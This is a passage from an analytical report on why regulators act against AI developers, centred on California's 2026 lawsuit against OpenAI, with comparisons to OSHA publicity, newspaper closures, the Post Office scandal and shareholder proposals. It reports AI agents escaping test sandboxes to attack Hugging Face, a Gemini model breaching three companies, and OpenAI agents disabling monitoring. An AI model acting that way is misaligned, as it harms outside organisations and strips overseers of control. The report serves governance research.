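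The Chinese experiment is unusually good evidence that attention helps, because complaints with the same wording reduced violations more than twice as much when other people could read them. It also required little mobilisation. The whole national effort needed 15 volunteers on an average day and produced 2,941 complaints in eight months. Regulators gave 1,161 formal responses, about two for every five complaints, even though officials had been told to answer citizens. Carpenter's results also show that more attention does not always lead to stricter regulation, since the public may be asking the regulator to hurry.

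## What moved regulators to act against AI developers in 2026

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, four months after AI agents that the company was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* calls this the first state lawsuit over the company's cyberattacks. Several things could help explain the lawsuit. The attack was serious, many people were worried about AI, and OpenAI had disclosed a good deal about what happened. The Attorney General who sued is elected and already had the legal powers he needed. The order of events makes some of these explanations more plausible than others.

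### OpenAI and the states before the attack

A year earlier, Attorney General Rob Bonta seemed to be on good terms with OpenAI. Bloomberg's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) quotes him as "encouraged" by a talk with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and by the company's response to a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT had guided a teenager to suicide. Bonta also cleared OpenAI's corporate restructuring that year. He signed a binding agreement that required security commitments from the company, including an internal committee to review each model's safety, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a newsletter item relaying Politico.

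Some campaigners thought the agreement was too weak. In May 2026 EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 groups, pressed Bonta to revisit it. A member of the coalition accused OpenAI of "blatant disregard for its nonprofit status" in a press release from the Economic Security Project. The groups wanted to protect the nonprofit's charitable assets and independence, a goal that had little to do with the danger of agents escaping from a test.

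Other states were pursuing OpenAI over its chatbot. Florida sued the company and Altman on 1 June, and the Florida Attorney General's Office alleged that they had put speed to market ahead of users' safety. Less than two weeks later, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reported a joint investigation of the company. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that 42 attorneys general were involved. Most states therefore already had lawyers looking into OpenAI when the attack happened, which made it easier for them to respond.

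### From the attack to the lawsuit

Hundreds of agents running on experimental models escaped a test environment that was supposed to be isolated, reached the public internet and broke into Hugging Face in an attack that lasted about two and a half days. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* notes that, by OpenAI's account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

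Other developers soon described similar failures. The Associated Press reported on 7 August, in a story carried by SHOOTonline, that one of Meta's models had hacked another company during a cybersecurity test. Meta blamed a "misconfiguration" in the test, which an outside firm, Irregular, was running. Anthropic had also described models going beyond their instructions and getting round other companies' security.

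Within two weeks of OpenAI's announcement, on 3 August, Iowa's Attorney General, Brenna Bird, led 15 states in demanding that the company explain itself (Iowa Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). The states argued that OpenAI might have broken existing consumer protection and data privacy laws (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). On 24 August, Alabama announced a subpoena, a legally binding demand for information (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). The attorneys general of Iowa, Pennsylvania and Alabama are Republicans and Bonta is a Democrat, so support for investigating came from both parties.

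Two days later, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. It reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI and Redwood Research published their own reports the same day. Officials could now compare OpenAI's account with those of outside researchers.

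Bonta announced a formal investigation in early September and said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start". NDTV reported that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic at about the same time, warning that AI could kill all humans. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* describes a "public reckoning" in these months over insiders' claims that the technology was developing too fast and threatened human existence.

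Coxon's resignation probably came too late to cause the investigation, which was already in the news by 6 September. But warnings like his did reach the attorneys general. Later that month, Bonta and colleagues from both parties wrote a letter asking Congress to regulate large AI models. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) attributes the letter to incidents at several leading developers and insiders' warnings about the pace of development.

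OpenAI kept disclosing problems while Bonta's office investigated. On 16 September the company published a framework for reporting incidents and promised to lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain". It then revealed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with the websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Bonta served his subpoena at the end of the month, and OpenAI said it looked forward to providing the information.

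About a week and a half after Americans voted on 3 November, the campaign group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX and asked for a pause in further AI development, as Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности* reports. Bonta filed California's lawsuit a few days later.

### What California alleges

Bonta makes two claims, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The first is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it develops and tests models, and that it let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission.

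The second claim is public nuisance, which is conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people, such as a factory filling a neighbourhood with smoke. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing puts businesses, public institutions and internet users at risk, and that this potential harm outweighs the social value of unsafe tests. He says the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and removed some of their safeguards for testing. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he also cites the company's own warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, which go back nearly a decade.

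The most quoted allegation is that the Hugging Face attack was "only one of 80 known incidents". According to the state, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These incidents are not all confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been minor, but the public can't judge how many without the details that the state says OpenAI has withheld.

Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI had supplied "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI denies this. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said it had briefed Bonta's office several times and had found no other incident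 as severe as the Hugging Face attack (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). The state replies that an OpenAI agent hacked into an Australian government portal for health statistics in June.

Pusateri also said that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI company has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, the organisations it had notified and the safeguards it had strengthened. Much of the state's case relies on OpenAI's disclosures. For example, Bonta cites the company's report in early October that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The two accounts don't necessarily conflict, because OpenAI could have been unusually open about some incidents and still have withheld the records the state needed.

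The state wants a court to order safer practices, including monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). It also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and pay up to $2,500 per violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, which OpenAI could easily afford. But a court could count violations differently. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson at $1,250 per violation, because it counted each of the company's misleading marketing communications as a violation.

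An order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than any fine. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery, the stage of the lawsuit when each side must hand over evidence, could also produce a fuller account of what happened. Bonta issued his subpoena to get such an account, and a judge can now rule on what OpenAI must produce. The public may learn much less if the parties settle before trial.

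### Laws older than AI

The complaint's heading cites the Unfair Competition Law and a Civil Code section on public nuisance, but not SB 53. The state could still rely on SB 53 within its first claim, because the Unfair Competition Law treats a breach of another law as an unlawful business practice. But the state is asking for the Unfair Competition Law's penalties rather than SB 53's much larger ones.

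Bonta had practical reasons to choose the older laws. Nobody reported injuries at Hugging Face, so the attack may fall outside SB 53's narrow definition of a critical safety incident. The older laws also let a court order a company to stop an unfair practice or remove a nuisance, while SB 53 does not provide for an order to halt a model.

The lawsuit is therefore better evidence of whether officials will act against AI developers than of whether they will enforce the new AI safety laws. California had a frontier AI law in force but seems to have sued mainly under laws written long before such models existed. States without AI safety laws could bring similar cases.

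No court has ruled on any of these allegations. Bonta repeated them in his weekly newsletter on 22 November, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*.

### Why Bonta sued OpenAI

Legal powers made the lawsuit possible but don't explain its timing, because Bonta had the same powers in September 2025, when he was praising OpenAI's response to a death. They also don't explain why he chose OpenAI. Myrow suggests that California has an edge because OpenAI is based there, but Meta and Anthropic are too, and both had disclosed breaches. Bonta's plan to hire technical experts, which Jenner & Block reported in late 2025, may have made more of a difference.

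The severity of the attack better explains why the state chose to sue OpenAI. Meta described a single breach and blamed an outside firm's test, while OpenAI failed for more than two days to notice that hundreds of its agents were attacking another company. According to the state, OpenAI had also lost control of agents dozens of other times. But the attack would not have led to a lawsuit if nobody had learned about it. Hugging Face detected it and told OpenAI, which then acknowledged its agents' role. A victim with less technical skill might never have traced the attack to an AI company.

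OpenAI's disclosures supplied evidence for the case, but they could also have made a lawsuit less likely if Bonta had accepted them as cooperation. Because he used them against the company, developers may now decide that reporting 80 losses of control is riskier than keeping quiet, especially if they expect the victims not to notice. Researchers could check whether OpenAI's reports under its September framework become less frequent or less detailed now that the state has sued.

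There is less evidence that a mobilised public caused the lawsuit. The 15 states wrote to OpenAI 13 days after its announcement, which left little time for anyone to organise a campaign. EyesOnOpenAI had been pressing Bonta since before the attack, but about a different problem. Public Citizen sued only days before he did, so his office is unlikely to have written its 31-page complaint in response. Public Citizen and the state probably both reacted to the summer's events.

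The attack's prominence in the news may have mattered more than public mobilisation. Coverage continued through August and September, and an attorney general who did nothing could expect reporters to ask why. Bonta also risked being blamed alongside OpenAI if he ignored the attack, because he had approved the company's restructuring on the condition that it keep its security commitments.

Seeking votes doesn't easily explain when Bonta acted. He announced the investigation and the subpoena before the 3 November election, when they could have helped him with voters, but he filed the lawsuit 13 days after it, though he may have needed that long to write it. He also took a political risk by suing. The Los Angeles Times reports that California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. This money helped turn the state's budget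 deficit into a surplus, so an attorney general concerned only with the state's finances might have left OpenAI alone.

On the other hand, Bonta clearly wants voters to know about the lawsuit. His office announced it under the headline *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026), and he promoted it again in his newsletter. That shows he expects credit for suing, but attorneys general publicise most of their big cases, and it doesn't show that he sued to get credit.

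OpenAI's alleged failure to answer questions may have triggered Bonta's decision to sue. He filed the lawsuit less than seven weeks after serving the subpoena, which is quick for a case of this kind. If OpenAI had handed over full records, he might have spent months reading them or negotiated a settlement. If the alleged failure did trigger the lawsuit, public attention helps explain why he investigated, and the company's resistance helps explain why he sued so soon.

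The emails, drafts and meeting notes of Bonta's office would help to separate these explanations, as would his treatment of other developers.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Public pressure | Staff discussed complaints or campaigns before deciding to act | They had settled on a lawsuit before the incident attracted much attention |
| Severity | The state also pursues serious incidents that got little coverage | It ignores equally serious incidents at other companies |
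| The company's disclosures | Each new step followed something OpenAI had admitted | The office already had the important facts from Hugging Face or other sources |
| An elected official's incentives | Polls or campaign advice influenced the timing | Career staff recommended the same steps at the same times |
| Existing legal powers | States with similar laws acted at similar rates, whatever the publicity | States with the same powers took no action |

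The incident reports that developers file confidentially under SB 53 could provide the best test, because an investigation that began with one could not be a response to an outcry over the incident. If Bonta's office acted on serious reports as quickly as it did on the Hugging Face attack, that would be good evidence that it doesn't need public pressure. Publicity would look much more important if the office acted only on incidents that later appeared in the newspapers.

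The same test could start with the 80 incidents, by checking which ones Bonta's office followed up before they became public. The office learned about many of them from OpenAI.

### Cases with more and less public attention

In January 2026, people were using Grok, the AI model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexual images of women and children without their consent. Many of the images appeared on Musk's social network, X, where victims could find pictures of themselves and the public could see what was wrong without reading an expert report. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, the British communications regulator, Ofcom, and the European Commission all opened investigations that month.

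Public attention probably helped to start these investigations so quickly, but in California it had not led to a lawsuit nearly nine months later. When Bonta's office summarised its work on AI at the start of October, it listed the Grok investigation but mentioned no resulting case. The same office sued OpenAI only four months after the Hugging Face attack. One possible reason for the difference is that xAI tightened its restrictions on such images in January, which made a court order less urgent.

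The breach of the Australian health portal, which held statistics on Medicare, the country's public insurance scheme, attracted much less attention in the United States. Public outcry isn't needed to explain Australia's inquiry, because a government has its own reasons to find out who has accessed its computers. In this respect the Australian government is more like Hugging Face than like a regulator. Officials may be less diligent when a breach affects only strangers, who are the people AI safety laws mostly require them to protect.

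It is unclear whether public attention contributed to the industry-wide investigation by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency. Myrow says the FTC opened it after the Hugging Face attack, but Axios, in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026), reports that it was under way before OpenAI disclosed the attack. If Axios is right, the FTC began a broad inquiry before the attack had alarmed the public, which would count against the claim that enforcement needs a mobilised public. However, people had been complaining about chatbots for some time, and the FTC might have been responding to them.

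The public learned about the FTC investigation only at the end of September, so for weeks or months nobody outside the agency could press it to continue. But an investigation is only an early step. Myrow notes that such investigations can take years, and the FTC might lose interest in this one if press coverage fades or the White House objects.

The European Commission's information requests to AI developers may be the best example of enforcement without mass mobilisation. Commission officials are not elected, and the AI Act lets them demand documents whether or not anyone is campaigning. But the Commission does not have to do anything difficult when a company answers a request. The claim that mobilisation is necessary would be refuted if the Commission pursued a developer that refused, over a matter the public was ignoring, until it complied or paid a fine. A request about documents that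 no newspaper has mentioned would be better evidence than one about the Hugging Face attack.

In Washington, public concern led to promises rather than enforcement. On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six companies, including Altman's deputy Greg Brockman, Musk, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, signed what CBS News describes as voluntary safety standards. The companies promised "robust internal controls". According to the Forbes article *White House releases 'Accord' between billionaire AI execs* (2026), the accord also covers an external auditor and a board committee. No official can sue a company for breaking it. Trump had already challenged state AI laws and resisted calls to slow AI development.

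The accord shows how an official can respond to public concern without enforcing anything. Trump got a signing ceremony with the heads of the companies, and the companies could say they had accepted safety standards. This is close to what Edelman meant by symbolic rewards for the public. The promises may still have some effect, since a company that publicly breaks one could be embarrassed, and a state might argue that the company had misled consumers.

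California's leaders responded to the same incidents differently from the White House, which preferred a voluntary accord. Governor Newsom signed two bills to strengthen AI safeguards and ordered research into a "kill switch" for AI agents. Attorney General Bonta was willing to sue, and served his subpoena the day after the signing ceremony in Washington. Californians may have been more worried about AI than other Americans, but the larger difference was probably between the officials, as at the EPA in 1983.

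## When investigative journalism changes enforcement

The public learned about the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI announced it. Companies often disclose less, and outsiders then depend on reporters. The effect of a newspaper story depends partly on who reads it.

Suppose a newspaper reports that a developer skipped the biological weapons test it had promised to run. If the Attorney General had no other way of knowing, the story might inform him, and he is the only person who needs to read it. If he already knew and had done nothing, the story might embarrass him into acting, but only if people he answers to, such as voters or legislators, read it too. Morton Mintz's article on thalidomide worked mostly by embarrassing officials, since they already had the facts.

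The story might also deter other developers from skipping their own tests. Their managers have to believe that exposure would harm them, but this can happen even if most of the public ignores the story. Or the story might alarm the developer's customers and investors, who could take their money elsewhere. Of these effects, only embarrassing an official usually needs a mass public, and even then a hostile legislative committee may be enough.

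Deterrence is the easiest to measure, because it changes the behaviour of companies that the story never mentioned.

### A press release and the workplaces nearby

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces American workplace safety law, but it and its state counterparts inspect fewer than 1 per cent of workplaces a year. In 2009 OSHA began sending a press release to local newspapers and trade publications when an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. David Michaels, who ran the agency, called this "regulation by shaming".

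The economist Matthew Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used the threshold to measure the effect of publicity. An employer fined $41,000 has probably behaved much like one fined $39,000, but is more likely to appear in the local paper. OSHA did not disclose the threshold, so employers couldn't aim to stay just below it, and Johnson found no sign that inspectors were adjusting fines to fall above or below it. He then examined inspection results over the next three years at other workplaces in the same sector within 5 kilometres of the fined employer.

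Johnson calculated the effect of a press release in a 2017 draft. OSHA's offices followed the rule loosely, so crossing the threshold raised the chance of a press release by only 26 percentage points. It also lowered violations at nearby workplaces by 0.45 per inspection. If the press releases caused that whole fall, each one reduced violations by 0.45 ÷ 0.26, or about 1.7 per inspection. That is a 73 per cent reduction from the average of 2.36 at workplaces near an employer just below the threshold. Serious accidents also became rarer, although there were few of them and that estimate is less certain.

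In the published article, Johnson estimates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to achieve as much as one press release. The draft put the number at 40 or more, but counted only workplaces within 5 kilometres. Johnson's slides from 2022 report improvements up to 50 kilometres away, and this wider range probably explains most of the difference. The comparison with inspections therefore depends heavily on how far the news travels.

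Johnson also tried to find out whose reaction employers feared. Where unions were strong, a press release led to about 3.9 fewer violations per inspection at nearby workplaces, including those without a union. It led to no improvement where unions were weak. He concludes that managers were trying to avoid trouble with their workers, who could use the bad publicity to demand safer conditions or higher pay.

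Other kinds of violation fell at least as much as those described in the press release. This is evidence against the possibility that managers were reacting to a sign of an OSHA crackdown. If they had been, they should have started with the hazards it described. Places with strong unions may differ in other ways, such as their politics, so Johnson's explanation is plausible but unproven. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020), a summary of the article, adds that coverage by local outlets made the press releases more effective.

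On this evidence, publicity changed behaviour only where it reached people who could put pressure on the employer. These were local workers, and most of the country never heard about the fines. AI developers have few unions, but their researchers are scarce and can leave for a rival. A story that made researchers unwilling to work for a careless developer might have a similar effect.

The newspapers in Johnson's study mostly repeated OSHA's findings. The agency had already inspected the workplace, issued the fine and written the press release. A reporter who accuses a company without an official finding may deter nearby companies less, because the accused company can deny the claim. American states can't use OSHA's method to enforce AI safety rules until they have found violations to publicise.

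### After a local newspaper closes

A second study, *When the local newspaper leaves town* (Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter, 2022), examined the closure of 33 American daily newspapers between 2003 and 2015 in places where large companies had plants, shops or offices. It compared violations at 1,357 of these facilities in the three years before and after a closure with violations at facilities elsewhere. The data covered penalties from 44 federal agencies for offences such as pollution, unsafe workplaces and fraud against the government.

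After a local newspaper closed, violations rose by 1.1 per cent and penalties by 15.2 per cent. Heese and colleagues take the larger rise in penalties as a sign that the average penalty per violation increased.

Both percentages should be read with care, because the researchers added one to every count and dollar total before taking logs. They did this because most facilities have no violations in most years, and zero has no logarithm. On the resulting scale, going from no violations to one is a step of 0.69, while going from no penalty to one of $15,000, roughly the median in their data, is a step of 9.6. The second step is about 14 times as large as the first, which is also about the ratio between the two reported effects.

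The gap could therefore arise without any violation becoming more serious, if 16 more facilities in every 1,000 received one ordinary penalty each year. The average facility had only 0.16 violations a year, so this would raise the number of violations by about 10 per cent, a much larger effect than a reader would infer from the 1.1 per cent figure.

Newspapers tend to close in places that are already struggling, where companies might break more rules anyway. Heese and colleagues checked for this in several ways. The effect was concentrated in counties with only one local newspaper, and among large companies that the press had covered most. They also examined closures that followed the arrival of Craigslist, a classified advertising website that took revenue from newspapers but had no obvious connection with how factories treated their workers. Those closures also led to more violations.

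The study counts only violations that regulators detected and punished. Penalties rose when the newspaper closed, but they should have fallen if local reporters had mainly been passing information to regulators. Any loss of tips was therefore smaller than the rise in misconduct. Toxic releases, which factories report whether or not anyone penalises them, also rose by about 18 per cent. Heese's explanation, quoted by Talking Biz News, is that a company can pay a regulator's penalty without harm to its reputation if the local media ignore it.

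Heese and colleagues found no significant change in the number of OSHA inspections after a local newspaper closed. Companies behaved worse once the reporters left, but the agencies kept fining them. This is evidence against the claim that enforcement stops when local attention does, at least for federal agencies with their own inspectors. A closure would probably do more to weaken enforcement by an attorney general who relies on news reports to learn of breaches.

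The study did not measure what the newspapers published, so the deterrent may have come from investigations, routine reports of fines, or just managers knowing that a reporter lived nearby.

### The British Post Office and its two audiences

Reporters in Britain published the central facts of a scandal almost fifteen years before most of the public noticed, so the case is a good test of how a larger audience affects enforcement.

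From 1999 the government-owned Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system from the Japanese technology company Fujitsu, in its branches. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run most branches, had to repay any shortfall that Horizon recorded, but many of the shortfalls did not exist. Courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, false accounting and similar offences in cases that relied on Horizon. The Post Office brought about 700 of these cases itself, because in England and Wales it could act as a private prosecutor.

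In May 2009, the trade magazine *Computer Weekly* published Rebecca Thomson's investigation into the cases of seven subpostmasters who blamed Horizon for their losses. The Post Office insisted that the system worked and carried on prosecuting. The article was unlikely to prompt the prosecutor to act, because the Post Office was both the prosecutor and the organisation accused.

But it did reach the victims. The Post Office had told many of them that nobody else was having problems with Horizon, and now they could read that this was false. Later that year Alan Bates, one of the seven, helped found a campaign group, the Justice for Subpostmasters Alliance.

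| Date | What the public could learn | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| May 2009 | *Computer Weekly* reports on seven subpostmasters | The Post Office keeps prosecuting |
| July 2013 | Second Sight, a firm of forensic accountants, reports defects in Horizon | The Post Office largely stops prosecuting over the next two years |
| August 2015 | The BBC programme *Panorama* interviews a former Fujitsu engineer | Ministers order no public inquiry |
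| December 2019 | The High Court rules that errors in Horizon could and did cause shortfalls | In 2020 the Criminal Cases Review Commission, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, refers dozens of convictions to the appeal courts |
| April 2021 | The Court of Appeal quashes 39 convictions | The government gives an existing inquiry the power to compel witnesses |
| January 2024 | ITV broadcasts a drama about Bates and the other victims | The Prime Minister promises a law to clear them |

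The Post Office also knew more than the public did, but information alone was not enough to make it put the convictions right. In July 2013 a barrister warned it in confidence that an expert witness from Fujitsu had failed to tell the courts about bugs he knew about. The Post Office did not give this advice to the people it had already convicted, who learned of it only years later.

The High Court ruling didn't depend on a mass audience. The 555 claimants needed a company willing to finance their lawsuit and a judge who could order the Post Office to hand over documents. *Computer Weekly* and a few other journalists, including the freelance reporter Nick Wallis, helped sustain the group's case. So a small number of people with a strong interest in the subject established most of the facts.

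The drama, *Mr Bates vs The Post Office*, ran on the first four evenings of January 2024, and millions watched it. More than a million people signed a petition to strip Paula Vennells, a former chief executive of the Post Office, of an honour. On 9 January she said she would return it. The next day Prime Minister Rishi Sunak promised a law to exonerate the victims. Parliament passed the law on 24 May, and it quashed the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland all at once. Before the drama, appeal courts had overturned fewer than 100, one case at a time.

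The drama showed viewers what the accusations had done to people like those on their own high street. Very little of it was new to anyone who had read the court judgments, but it aired in an election year, and ministers suddenly faced a political risk if they let the appeals continue at their existing pace.

But audience size can't be the whole explanation, because *Panorama* had put the scandal on national television in 2015, when the Post Office could still deny that Horizon was to blame. By 2024 a judge had settled the question, and the public inquiry had been hearing witnesses for nearly two years. In December 2023 the government's advisory board on compensation had recommended overturning the convictions as a group. As with the oil spills Birkland studied, sudden public attention had the most effect when someone had already prepared a proposal.

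The inquiry and the compensation schemes would have continued without the drama. But it is hard to believe that Parliament would have cleared hundreds of people in under five months if few voters had known about them. The law was drastic because it overrode the courts and cleared whole categories of cases without examining each one. Ministers accepted that it might also clear some people who had stolen money.

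The law also provided redress rather than punishment. Since 2020, the police had been investigating possible crimes by people involved in the prosecutions, and in 2024 they said they did not expect to seek charges until after the inquiry's final report. Public anger could get the victims cleared much faster than it could get anyone punished, because a criminal case still needed proof against particular individuals.

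### Meta's rules for its chatbots

On 14 August 2025, Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (2025) described an internal document of more than 200 pages that set out what chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram were allowed to say. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document, according to the story as carried by Global News, *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. The rules let a chatbot hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child. They also let it argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

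After Reuters sent its questions, Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages about flirting with children. The story had not yet appeared, so no reader or official had reacted. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called the passages erroneous. The company may have been correcting a mistake it had only just noticed, but it also had good reason to expect an outcry.

The reporting changed less than that correction suggests. Stone said Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters had flagged, and the company declined to provide the new version of the document. He also admitted that Meta had inconsistently enforced its ban on such conversations with minors. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell from the corrected rules whether the chatbots had changed.

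Officials responded within days. On 15 August the Republican senator Josh Hawley, chair of a Senate subcommittee on crime, announced an investigation. In *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, Hawley (2025) gave the company until 19 September to produce every version of the document and records showing who had decided to change it. The Democratic senator Markey urged Meta "again" to keep minors away from its chatbots, so an earlier request had evidently failed.

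Ten days later, 44 attorneys general from both parties wrote to Meta and other AI companies. The Tennessee Attorney General's *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States in Demanding Companies End Predatory AI* (2025) lists 13 recipients, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. 404 Media's *Attorneys General To AI Chatbot Companies* notes that the letter cited the reporting. The attorneys general warned the companies that they would "answer for it" if they knowingly harmed children.

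The attorneys general seem to have been thinking of their own record. Their letter said social networks had harmed children partly because "government watchdogs did not do their job fast enough", according to PPC Land. Officials who have acted too late once may need less public pressure the next time, because they can imagine the criticism.

The letter was a warning and imposed no fines. Hawley could demand documents and hold hearings, but a senator can't penalise a company. On 11 September the FTC went further and ordered Meta and six other companies to explain how they tested companion chatbots and protected children. It used a power meant for studying an industry rather than prosecuting a particular firm. Parents had also begun to sue chatbot companies over their children's deaths, so the Reuters story was at most one of the FTC's reasons.

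*The Wall Street Journal* had already reported part of the story, that Meta's chatbots flirted and engaged in sexual role play with teenagers. According to *If You Harm Kids, You Will Answer, Attorneys General Say* (Mobley, 2025), two senators demanded accountability in April, four months before Reuters published its findings. The senators were probably responding to the earlier reporting.

Reuters added written proof that Meta's staff had approved the behaviour. An executive can dismiss a flirting chatbot as a malfunction, but a rule that allows flirting is much harder to explain away. The story embarrassed officials, but it also gave them a specific document to ask for, which could serve as evidence of what the company knew. Almost any parent would understand the danger, which gave politicians in both parties a reason to respond quickly. A story about a missing safety test would have neither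 advantage unless the reporter obtained internal records and could explain why the test mattered.

### Gemini and the three companies

In September 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* asked Google about a cybersecurity test in May. Google then confirmed that one of its Gemini models had broken into the systems of three real companies, according to Anews' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026). Irregular, the firm also running Meta's test, had given the model a fictional target that shared its name with a real company, and had left internet access open by mistake. The model guessed passwords to get into one company's service and entered the other two with login details it found in public online repositories.

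Irregular told Google about the intrusions at the end of July. Google did not announce them, and when it confirmed them about seven weeks later, it argued that it hadn't needed to disclose them because they had caused no harm. It compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which companies reward outsiders for finding security flaws. But unlike participants in a bug bounty, Gemini had not been invited and got into these systems by accident. Jack Cable, who runs the security company Corridor, objected that models were going beyond their limits and carrying out real cyberattacks.

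Google probably had no legal duty to report the intrusions to California as a critical safety incident, because under SB 53 losing control of a model counts only if somebody dies or gets hurt. If Google had no such duty, a newspaper obtained information that the state's reporting system was not designed to collect.

The story made the intrusions public, but there is less evidence that it changed anything else. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Irregular said it had fixed all the known faults "weeks ago", so we can't credit the reporting with making the tests safer. Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test* reports that Google said it had informed the three companies and federal authorities. If it did so before the Journal called, the authorities learned nothing new from the story.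 Google defended its silence and did not promise to disclose the next incident. Neither Google nor Irregular named the companies or the model version.

The story may have been more useful to state attorneys general, who had no automatic access to what Google told federal officials. Two months later, however, California sued only OpenAI. The difference in severity could explain that choice. By Google's account, Gemini stopped once it identified the systems as real, whereas OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for more than two days. Google's account also gave the state much less usable evidence than OpenAI's long reports did.

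The Gemini report has so far received wide publicity but led to no visible enforcement. Newspapers in several countries covered it in a month when many people were already worried about AI agents. Yet the publicity has not led to a penalty, or even to a public demand for Google's records like the one it prompted for Meta's. Officials may still be looking into the report privately, and the FTC's investigation of the industry could cover it.

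Exposés that officials ignored are hard to count, because reporters rarely return to a story to write that nothing happened. People remember the Post Office scandal and the Meta document because something happened afterwards. A list of famous exposés will therefore make journalism look more powerful than it is. Johnson avoided this bias by including all the fines near a threshold, whether or not the publicity achieved anything, and Heese and colleagues did much the same with newspaper closures. A similar study of AI would take every exposé from a given year and record what officials had done about each one twelve months later.

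## Whether investors can obtain audits and incident disclosure

Shareholders can ask an AI developer's board how often the company loses control of its models, whereas a reporter would need a source inside the company. In the United States, a shareholder can usually also put the request to a vote of all shareholders. Investors might therefore obtain safety information that the state AI laws keep confidential, without waiting for a regulator. But they can file proposals only at companies with publicly traded shares, and their requests carry much less weight where the founders control most of the votes.

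### From a filing to a vote

Suppose a pension fund wants a listed AI developer to hire an outside auditor to check whether it ran the safety tests it promised. Under Rule 14a-8, a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulation, the fund can submit a shareholder proposal of up to 500 words. The company must print the proposal in its proxy statement, which describes what shareholders will vote on, unless it has a valid reason to leave it out. The fund must have held at least $25,000 of shares for one year, $15,000 for two years or $2,000 for three. The proposal usually has to reach the company at least 120 days before the anniversary of its last proxy statement, or by about the end of November for a vote in May.

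The company can print the proposal alongside the board's reasons for opposing it, negotiate with the fund, or try to exclude it, for example on the ground that it deals with ordinary business or tries to micromanage the company. If the fund asks for a general report on AI safety, it may get a few pages that reveal nothing, but if it names the tests and the auditor, the company can accuse it of micromanagement.

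If the proposal reaches the ballot, most shareholders vote online or by post before the meeting, and the company must report the count to the SEC within four business days. State law leaves directors to run the company, so the result is usually advisory and the board can lawfully ignore it, even if the proposal wins 90 per cent of the vote.

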